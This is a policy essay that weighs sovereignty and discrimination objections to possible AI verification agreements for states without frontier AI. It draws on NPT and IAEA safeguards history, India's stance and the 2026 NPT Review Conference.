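# Sovereignty and Discrimination Objections to AI Verification by States Outside the Frontier

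## Background: nuclear inspection, AI verification and who holds the compute

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check that the others are keeping it. They can do some of this from outside a country, for instance with satellites. Intrusive verification requires access to a state's sites, equipment, records or people.

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or regulate the most advanced AI, and many of the proposals depend on intrusive verification. If governments adopt one, it may also apply to states outside the frontier, meaning those that host no developer of the most advanced AI models and hold little of the computing power needed to train them. These states could have to admit inspectors, account for their chips or accept limits on what they train.

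The closest precedent is nuclear inspection. For more than fifty years, most states have opened their nuclear programs to international inspection under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not require five states with nuclear weapons to do the same.

### The NPT and its two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, whatever it does later. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

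Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Safeguards apply to all uranium, plutonium and thorium in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. The article also bars all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. A country that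 wants to buy fuel or a reactor therefore has a commercial as well as a legal reason to accept inspection. The IAEA must also avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

In return, Article IV preserves every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", so long as the party keeps to Articles I and II. It also commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI obliges each party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections to check progress. Article III, by contrast, requires a state's safeguards agreement to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has long complained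 about this difference.

Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

The five nuclear-weapon states admit some inspectors. All five have signed agreements that let the IAEA apply safeguards at selected civilian facilities. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, describes these as voluntary offer agreements.

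### What inspectors may do

A non-nuclear-weapon state meets its Article III duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the state begins by setting up a national accounting system, sending the agency an initial report of its nuclear material and supplying design information for each facility. It then reports changes in the inventory, and it has 72 hours to report a suspected loss.

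Inspectors may then visit a facility at any stage from construction to decommissioning to compare it with its declared design. These visits can include control rooms and storage rooms that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors also make ad hoc inspections to check the initial report. In this early period, they may go to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present.

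Once the state and the agency have agreed on "strategic points" in each facility, routine inspections narrow to those points and the accounting records. At a strategic point, inspectors can measure the material, take samples, apply seals and install surveillance equipment. They may make some routine inspections at random and without warning. The state's officials may accompany them if this causes no delay.

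If the agency still considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover places and records that routine inspections do not. It must first consult the state, and the extra access depends on the state's agreement or, failing that, on a procedure for settling disputes. The agency has seldom used this power.

Two exceptions to standard safeguards matter for later comparisons. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not prohibit, such as submarine fuel. It does this under an arrangement with the agency, which gets no access to classified information about the military activity.

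For two decades, nuclear inspectors mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Experts assumed that a secret program would show up as material missing from a declared one. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons program in 1991 disproved this by showing that a state could run secret and declared programs with no obvious link between them. *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (Trust & Verify, 2011) recounts this history and the IAEA's response up to 1997, when its Board approved a model text for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol.

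Under an Additional Protocol, a state also declares uranium mines, development plans, exports of specified equipment, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to any place on a nuclear site, to decommissioned facilities and to other declared locations, and notice can be shorter than two hours. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any location, declared or not, though a state that cannot provide this access may offer a nearby location or other means.

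The protocol bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It also lets a state ask for managed access, for example a route through a building that keeps inspectors away from commercial secrets or physical hazards. The route must still let inspectors make the checks they came to make.

Concluding an Additional Protocol is voluntary. The 2010 NPT Review Conference called it a sovereign decision, though the *Trust & Verify* article argues that the protocol only spells out duties states already have. On 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and 138 of those 144 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia each brought a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2026, according to a statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic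 service.

### How the IAEA Board handles non-compliance

The IAEA's Board of Governors, rather than its inspectors, passes judgment on a state. The Board has 35 member states. Under the IAEA Statute, the General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects 22 of them by region, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13 from among the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Each governor has one vote, none has a veto, and a simple majority decides most questions.

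Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out how the agency responds to non-compliance. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the non-compliance immediately and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of supplied materials, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions that bind other countries.

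The Board has a good deal of discretion in practice because the Statute never defines non-compliance. The process is automatic in theory, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points to the word "shall" at each step. But as the Arms Control Association notes elsewhere, the Board is a political body that decides both whether a reported failure counts as non-compliance and when the Security Council needs to hear of it. Findings of non-compliance are rare. VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna, counted six cases up to June 2022.

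In Iran's case, the Board took almost 15 months to go from finding non-compliance to voting to report it to the Security Council. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate on undeclared nuclear material and activities. A year later, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a Board resolution adopted by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, repeated the finding but left open when the Board would report to the Security Council. The Board voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

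Russia and China voted against, and both can veto action in the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore considers a Council response unlikely. The five states with a veto are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so each can block any penalties after a finding against itself or a friendly state.

### What an AI agreement might verify

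No international AI agreement with inspections is in force. There are only proposals and technical studies, so claims about how AI verification would work are predictions.

Most proposals for verifying AI begin with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the reasons. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, track and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Large AI projects need many chips, usually in big data centers that are hard to hide. Few companies make or own the most advanced chips.

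An agreement could check where chips are, from the factory to the data center. It could also check the size of a training run, which researchers measure in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. The arithmetic is simple:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

$C$ is the total FLOP, $N$ the number of chips, $p$ each chip's peak operations per second, $u$ the fraction of that peak the chips reach, and $t$ the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of peak would perform about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their type and the time available can therefore calculate an upper limit on a run's total FLOP without seeing the model.

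Checking how a data center uses its chips is harder than counting them. The same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one for users, and an inspector cannot determine which is happening from the number of chips. An agreement might also cover the training data, whether a developer followed declared safety procedures, or whether a model is used for military purposes.

States could combine several means of checking:

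- **Declarations.** A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before granting access. The UN advisers consider this technically feasible, but warn that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.
- **Inspections.** Auditors would visit sites and examine equipment and records. Protection for whistleblowers could add evidence from employees. A government may resist because even basic facts, such as a data center's location or capacity, can give away strategic information.
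- **Monitoring devices.** Tamper-detecting meters could record how much power chips draw and how much data passes between them, but could not reveal the content of the computation. More ambitious designs would build verification into the chip. Expert estimates for doing this between rival states run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".
- **Intelligence.** Satellite images and spying need no cooperation from the state under scrutiny. They can reveal a new data center or power plant, and very little about what the computers inside are doing.

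In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

The study deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train a large model across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones. The UN advisers add that a developer could escape some checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Either possibility would give negotiators a reason to include countries that have no leading developer.

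### Who holds the compute

Estimates of national shares differ according to whether one counts chips by location, by owner or by the models trained on them.

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Epoch published this estimate, the latest by location, on 27 October 2026 and summarizes it in *Geopolitics of AI*.

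Smuggling makes such counts uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought computing capacity equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from trade with Malaysia, a state outside the frontier. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

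Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates from data on chip acquisitions that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The share of compute located in each country may differ from these ownership figures, because companies also build data centers abroad.

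Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world AI compute capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. It counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though this count does not reflect their size.

Some wealthy states are outside the frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers. It also cautions that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely.

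Good figures on where developers are based are harder to find. The best available proxy is a chart by Dror Poleg, with data to 7 August 2026. It adds up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch database, splitting multinational models equally between the countries involved. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. The chart leaves little doubt about where frontier training happens, though it covers only models that Epoch lists as notable and so could miss smaller efforts elsewhere.

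### Two separate objections

The sovereignty objection is that verification intrudes on matters a state is entitled to control. A government could raise it even if every country faced the same inspections. The discrimination objection is that the rules, or their effects, treat states unequally without a relevant difference to justify it, and a government could object on this ground even if the inspections were very light.

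## Discrimination: different rules for two classes of state

A rule can be unequal and still be fair. Countries let only licensed surgeons operate, and few people complain, because training is a relevant difference. Unequal treatment is discrimination only when no such difference justifies it, but diplomats often use the word for any rule that treats states differently. Anyone weighing the charge therefore has to identify the unequal treatment and then determine whether anything justifies it.

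### Four forms of unequal treatment

An arms agreement can treat states unequally in four ways. The NPT text published online by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, contains three of them outright and a trace of the fourth.

| Form | Meaning | In the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal permission | Some states may do what others may not | Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons. No article bars the five nuclear-weapon states from making more. |
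| Unequal inspection | Some states must admit inspectors and others need not | Article III requires safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. |
| Unequal voice | Some states have more say over the rules | Article VIII gives each of the five a permanent veto over amendments. |
| Unequal benefit | Some states gain more from what the agreement offers | Article IV promises peaceful nuclear technology to all. Article V treats nuclear explosives differently. |

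The nuclear-weapon states' greater say over the treaty has limits. An amendment also needs the vote of every party that sits on the IAEA Board when the proposal circulates, so some non-nuclear-weapon states have a veto too. The 1995 decision to extend the treaty needed only a majority of the parties. Review conferences, which the parties hold about every five years, work by consensus, so any party can block an outcome.

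The text of the NPT shares benefits equally, whatever suppliers have done in practice. The one exception, now obsolete, concerns peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbors. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions at a low price, with no charge for research and development. But Article II forbade them to build the devices, so they could only buy a service that the five nuclear-weapon states controlled.

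### The argument and its premises

Critics of the NPT have made the charge of discrimination in many ways. Most versions fit this outline:

1. The treaty sorts states by a past date.
2. The sorting gives one class lasting privileges.
3. No difference in conduct or need justifies those privileges.
4. The treaty is therefore unjust, and a state may refuse it.

The first premise is correct, because Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it tested in 1964, while India, which first tested in 1974, does not. The cutoff can be defended, since giving the same status to any state that tested later would have rewarded testing. A treaty meant to stop the number of nuclear-armed states from growing has to close the list at some point, and any date will look arbitrary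 to a state that narrowly missed it.

The second premise is partly a legal matter. The NPT does not forbid the five from having nuclear weapons, though it never says they may keep them for good. V.C. Trivedi, India's delegate at the Geneva talks that produced the treaty, called this a "tacit licence" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). The privileges are provisional in law, since Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate on disarmament. But they have lasted 56 years so far, the treaty sets no date for the five to give up their weapons, the 1995 extension removed the treaty's own end date, and any of the five can veto a change to it.

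Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Past conduct is a poor defense of the line between the two classes, because the treaty takes no account of how the five had behaved. Trivedi thought that if negotiators had to be suspicious of anyone, they should start with the powerful states that already had the weapons. Need is not a much better defense, because a country with a hostile nuclear-armed neighbor has at least as good a claim to need a deterrent as Britain or France.

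The remaining reason for treating the two groups differently is practical. Five states already had nuclear weapons and nobody could make them disarm, whereas the rest could still agree not to acquire them. This gives the five no better moral claim to the weapons, and it justifies the inequality only as long as the others are safer under the treaty than without it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A sovereign state may decline any treaty, but the dispute is over whether unfairness is a good enough reason to do so. Sweden, which had joined the NPT, argued in 1974 that it was not. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1974), the Swedish delegate Inga Thorsson called the treaty "discriminatory by nature" but said the whole world should support it anyway because of its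 purpose. The Soviet delegate had complained that such criticism eroded the treaty, and Thorsson replied that the nuclear powers were weakening it themselves by not carrying out Article VI.

### Restraint, consent and the disarmament bargain

A state that joins the NPT gives up nuclear weapons, but so do most of its neighbors, and many governments gain more from their neighbors' restraint than they lose from their own. Brazil is safer if Argentina has no nuclear weapons, and vice versa. Graham and Shaw (1998) link the treaty's extension to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security; Graham led American efforts at the 1995 conference. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives this reply some support by pointing out that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s, though it is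 hard to know how much of that is due to the treaty.

Mutual restraint justifies asking non-nuclear-weapon states to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, but it does not justify exempting the five nuclear-weapon states from inspections or giving each of them a veto over amendments to the treaty. Argentina and Brazil would be just as safe from each other if inspectors had the same rights in France. The benefit of mutual restraint also depends on geography, and a state whose main rival already has nuclear weapons gains much less.

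A second reply is that the non-nuclear-weapon states consented to the NPT. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the IAEA's record, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Argentina, Brazil and India abstained, as did France, which had nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, each of which chose to join.

That is good evidence that most governments prefer the treaty to having none, but weaker evidence that the terms are fair, since people accept unfair contracts when the alternative is worse. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the draft, and Trivedi complained that the two powers and their allies had spent about a year on it before the non-aligned countries saw the full text. Romania's delegate told the same meeting that he hoped the offer to negotiate was genuine and not a case of "take it or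 leave it". Refusing safeguards also limited a state's access to nuclear trade, since Article III tied that trade to them. Other states' consent also doesn't answer the objections of a state that never consented.

The third reply is that the division was meant to be temporary. The draft that the two powers presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico proposed adding an article on disarmament. Trivedi would have preferred a specific program of disarmament, but he recognized that the nuclear powers would not accept one, so he suggested an article affirming their resolve to disarm. The final treaty includes such an article as Article VI.

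Many writers describe the result as a bargain. In Chatham House's account, the non-nuclear states give up nuclear weapons in exchange for progress on disarmament by the five nuclear states. Trivedi had rejected this idea earlier in 1967, when he told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that non-proliferation had nothing to do with a quid pro quo and that nobody wanted compensation. In his view, a growing American or Soviet arsenal was itself proliferation. Diplomats call this vertical proliferation, and they call the spread of the bomb to new states horizontal proliferation.

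If disarmament is what the five give in exchange for non-proliferation, they could in principle offer something else instead, such as cheap reactors or security guarantees. No other benefit can replace disarmament if it is part of the same prohibition. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025) is closer to Trivedi's position. It says that non-proliferation draws its legitimacy from the larger aim of nuclear disarmament, and that pursuing one without the other is unsustainable.

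On either view, the five have not done enough to show that the division is temporary. The two largest arsenals are much smaller than in 1985, when, according to Chatham House, arsenals were near their Cold War height. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years. China is building up its forces faster, France has announced an expansion and the United States has threatened to resume nuclear testing. The Non-Aligned Movement had already concluded in October 2025 that the nuclear-weapon states had "regressed" on their commitments. It wants deadlines, measurable steps and standard reports on the number and type of warheads.

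### India's refusal to sign

India has made the discrimination argument for longer and more fully than any other country. It called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory non-proliferation treaty in 1965. In September 1967, Trivedi went through the American and Soviet draft article by article.

He complained that Article II banned only states without nuclear weapons from making them, and he wanted it to ban anyone from making more. He noticed that Article I barred a nuclear power from helping a non-nuclear state to get the bomb, but not from helping another nuclear power. He also objected to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives and to what he called a double veto on amendments.

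The draft still had no article on inspection. Trivedi proposed that if the eventual text singled out "non-nuclear-weapon States", the negotiators should delete those words. Inspections could then be as strict as the nuclear powers were willing to accept for themselves. India would have been content with checks on plants that make weapons-grade material and on transfers of weapons and such material, leaving out mines and ordinary reactors, but it would not object to stricter checks if they applied to every state.

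The Indian government was more calculating in private. In *NPT and Security Assurances*, a secret note to his superiors, Ambassador M.A. Husain (1968) listed India's four public objections to the treaty: it did not stop existing arsenals from growing, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear energy, and imposed inspection only on states without nuclear weapons. He called the first objection "purely tactical" and not very convincing, since most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states. He also wanted India to mention unequal inspection only lightly. The United States and Britain had offered to open civil plants to inspectors, subject to national security. Husain thought the offer was largely illusory, but that pressing the point would mainly embarrass the Soviet Union, which refused to make a similar offer.

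Nine days later, P.N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, wrote *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), which began from India's own interests. He took the growth of existing arsenals more seriously than Husain did and told the delegate to stress it. He also pointed to China, a hostile neighbor with nuclear weapons that was not going to sign. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that any stronger language other countries proposed on disarmament would not go far enough, and the delegate was to vote for it and then explain that it fell short.

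IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study from an Indian defense institute, concludes that the government had decided to reject the treaty before the final joint draft appeared, and that it used idealistic arguments to cover its pursuit of national interests. The archival papers do suggest this, but they hurt India's credibility more than its argument, because a treaty can be unfair even if the country that complains has other reasons for staying out. The more useful lesson for a future negotiator is that better drafting would probably not have brought India in. Trivedi had asked for an article on disarmament, and when Article VI supplied one, India dismissed it as an "imperfect obligation" with no sanction behind it.

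### "Against Nuclear Apartheid"

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and carried out five more tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, then senior adviser on defense and foreign affairs to India's prime minister, defended the tests to an American audience in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. According to IDSA, Indian diplomats had already spoken of "atomic apartheid" in the 1960s, when the United States proposed to sell peaceful nuclear explosions as a service.

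Singh's case begins with the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995. India could have kept its nuclear option without openly arming itself, he writes, so long as the world had not formally accepted anyone's nuclear weapons. The unconditional extension made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. Then in 1996, in what Singh calls coercion, negotiators of a treaty banning nuclear tests made its entry into force depend on ratification by 44 named countries, including India, which had already refused to join.

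Singh writes that nuclear protection covers the members of a security partnership that stretches "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", as well as the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia. China has its own weapons, which leaves only Africa and southern Asia without protection. Singh calls these different standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". If deterrence works in the West, he asks, why would it not work in India? He would accept either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

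The survey of nuclear protection is the best part of the essay, because it shows that many states that renounced the bomb still rely on an ally's nuclear deterrent. Japan and Germany therefore give up much less by joining the NPT than a non-aligned country would, even though all three would sign the same text as non-nuclear-weapon states. But nearly every African state also lacks this protection, and nearly all of them joined, so lack of protection cannot by itself explain or justify India's refusal.

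Equal security for everyone is also a dangerous principle if it means that any threatened state may have nuclear weapons. It would then cover Pakistan, which tested on 28 and 30 May and which Singh accepts as a nuclear-weapon state, and any other country with a frightening neighbor. If many of these countries acted on it, they would lose the protection of mutual restraint. Singh wrote that India still wanted global disarmament, but one of his headings is "Join the Club", and much of the essay reads as a case for moving India into the privileged class of states. At the time, an article in the South Asian magazine Himal denied that the principled global arguments had anything to do with the tests, and recalled that India itself had considered nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

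### The supplier waiver of 2008

Ten years after the tests, the main nuclear exporters gave India access to civil nuclear trade without requiring it to join the NPT. Squassoni (2008) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had refused to sell to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. The rule had cut off India, Pakistan and Israel. On 6 September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group's 45 members waived it for India alone.

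*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had volunteered to do. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It would also control its nuclear exports, refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology, continue its pause in nuclear testing and work toward a treaty to end production of material for weapons. In return, NSG members could sell it nuclear equipment and technology for safeguarded civil facilities.

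The waiver did not require India to stop making nuclear weapons, and it did not automatically end trade if India tested again. American law did require a cutoff in that event, unless the president waived it. Squassoni notes that American suppliers could therefore lose a market that their foreign competitors kept. India signed many agreements with foreign suppliers in the following years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, while uncertainty over India's liability law held American companies back.

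*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime". WILPF, a women's peace organization, said that the waiver violated the NPT and that the United States had used strong-arm pressure on six governments that opposed it. The legal charge is debatable, because Article III requires safeguards on the material a country sells, and the waiver kept them. The demand for safeguards on everything else in the buyer's country came from the suppliers' own 1992 rule.

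The charge of unfairness is stronger, and by 2008 the states with a grievance were those that had accepted full inspection. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must renounce the bomb and open all its nuclear material to inspection before it can buy a reactor. India could buy reactors while keeping its weapons and opening only the facilities it declared civilian. Forty years earlier, India's Trivedi had demanded that inspections apply to every state alike, but now India benefited from an exception.

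The suppliers could answer that they judged India on its conduct, which is a more relevant difference than a date in 1967 and one that a state can change. But the waiver set no general criteria that Pakistan or anyone else could try to meet, so it replaced a fixed date with an exception for one named state. India has since told a UN committee that there is "no question" of its joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to Madhyamam's *India votes against United Nations draft resolutions on NPT*.

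### The 2026 Review Conference

The four-week meeting of NPT parties in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the United States had in 2015 over a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. This time there were two simultaneous disputes.

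One dispute was over a sentence in the draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no way to reach agreement and never put the draft to a decision.

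The other dispute was about disarmament, and the five nuclear-weapon states were on the same side. They had quarreled in public over testing and one another's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that the drafters cut or weakened, including passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a pause in producing material for weapons, as well as criticism of new and expanding arsenals. The drafters also dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

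Even a modest reporting duty shrank during the drafting, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the last day. Earlier drafts had the five nuclear-weapon states discuss their progress with the other parties in every review cycle. The last version limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". The non-nuclear states did win one fight, blocking a US attempt to remove language supporting the test ban.

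The conference adopted nothing because of Iran's quarrel with the United States. The dispute over disarmament explains why so few delegations minded. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft. Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters, and thought other disagreements could have blocked it anyway. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states.

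The disarmament dispute matters more for the discrimination argument. The defense that the NPT's two classes are temporary depends on the five nuclear-weapon states treating them as temporary, and in 2026 all five resisted wording that said so. Article VI still binds them, since a failed conference does not change the treaty, but non-nuclear governments now have better evidence for doubting that the five will ever act on it.

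### What would carry the argument over to AI

The same argument would apply most clearly to a hypothetical AI agreement that gave some states permissions based on a status other states could never acquire. For example, an agreement could let countries continue training the most advanced models if they had trained one above a certain number of FLOP by a certain date, and forbid all others to start. That date would separate the two classes of state, as 1 January 1967 does in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

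A single ceiling on training for all countries would avoid setting different rules for two classes of state, but it might still produce a similar result. States that already had powerful models when the ceiling took effect could keep using them, and the others could never catch up. A government outside the frontier could fairly object unless the agreement also dealt with existing models.

Exempting the leading states from inspection, as Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear-weapon states, would support the discrimination argument. An agreement could instead require inspection of every data center above a given size, in any country. Most of the burden would then fall on the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute. Trivedi's test would work well here because a negotiator could take any clause that names a class of states and ask whether the leading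 powers would still accept it if it applied to every state.

Unequal voice could make either privilege last. If the leading states could veto amendments, they could keep an advantage that everyone else had accepted as temporary. The Non-Aligned Movement already asks that the UN discuss military uses of AI with all member states "on equal footing", though this request is about who takes part in talks, not about inspections. Unequal benefit is the only form of inequality that the argument does not need. It would still matter politically, since a state that gets little in return has less reason to tolerate the others.

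An AI agreement would therefore have to permit one class of states more than others, or inspect it less, and give that class some means of keeping its position. Defenders would then have to justify the agreement, and the best justification for the NPT may be weaker for AI. Brazil and Argentina each gained from the other's promise not to build a bomb because the other might have built one. Two states that cannot train a frontier model gain little by promising each other not to, so most of their added security would have to come from restraint by the states that can.

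## Sovereignty: what a state consents to when it admits inspectors

Even an AI agreement that treated every country alike could face the sovereignty objection, which covers at least three different claims:

- **Consent:** nobody may inspect a state that has not agreed to inspection.
- **Scope:** inspectors may do only what the state agreed to, and nobody may widen their powers without asking it again.
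- **Secrecy:** inspectors may not learn or pass on secrets that have nothing to do with whether the state is complying.

Few lawyers dispute the consent claim. A treaty does not bind a state that stays out of it, which is why the IAEA cannot demand to see India's military reactors. Even the far-reaching inspections that the UN Security Council ordered in Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War, rested on a very general kind of consent. Iraq, like every UN member, had promised in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

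Scope and secrecy cause more trouble in practice, since either can come up whenever an inspector asks to open a door.

### The *Wimbledon* judgment

The classic reply to sovereignty objections comes from the case of the British steamship *Wimbledon*. In March 1921 the ship was carrying munitions to Danzig for Poland when Germany refused to let it through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that it was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, and that no treaty could take away a sovereign state's right to stay neutral.

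The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany in 1923. It found that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by making a promise in a treaty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

A government that concludes a safeguards agreement is exercising its sovereignty, so it cannot later object that the mere presence of inspectors violates that sovereignty. By the same reasoning, a state that has not signed is entitled to refuse.

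The judgment does not settle the scope claim. If inspectors get their authority from what a state agreed to, that authority ends where the agreement ends. The court also accepted that a limit on sovereign rights is a reason to read a doubtful clause narrowly, though it would not contradict the clause's plain words. A government resisting a new kind of inspection can therefore cite the *Wimbledon* as readily as the inspectors' lawyers can. The judgment does not settle the secrecy claim either, which depends on what a particular agreement lets inspectors see and what they do with it afterwards.

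Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power with little choice, but the court still held it to the text. Modern law voids a treaty that one state forces on another by illegal military means, but it gives little protection to a state that signed under economic pressure. A country that accepted AI inspections because it could not otherwise buy chips would have given legally valid consent, even if its people thought the bargain unfair.

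### The non-aligned working paper of April 2025

*Safeguards* (2025), a four-page working paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, urges every state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement to conclude one and calls on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards too. It also says that countries outside the NPT should get no nuclear cooperation unless they accept comprehensive safeguards. This goes beyond Article III of the treaty, which requires safeguards only on what a country sells. The group therefore gives less weight to the freedom of India, Israel and Pakistan to choose their obligations than to that of its own members.

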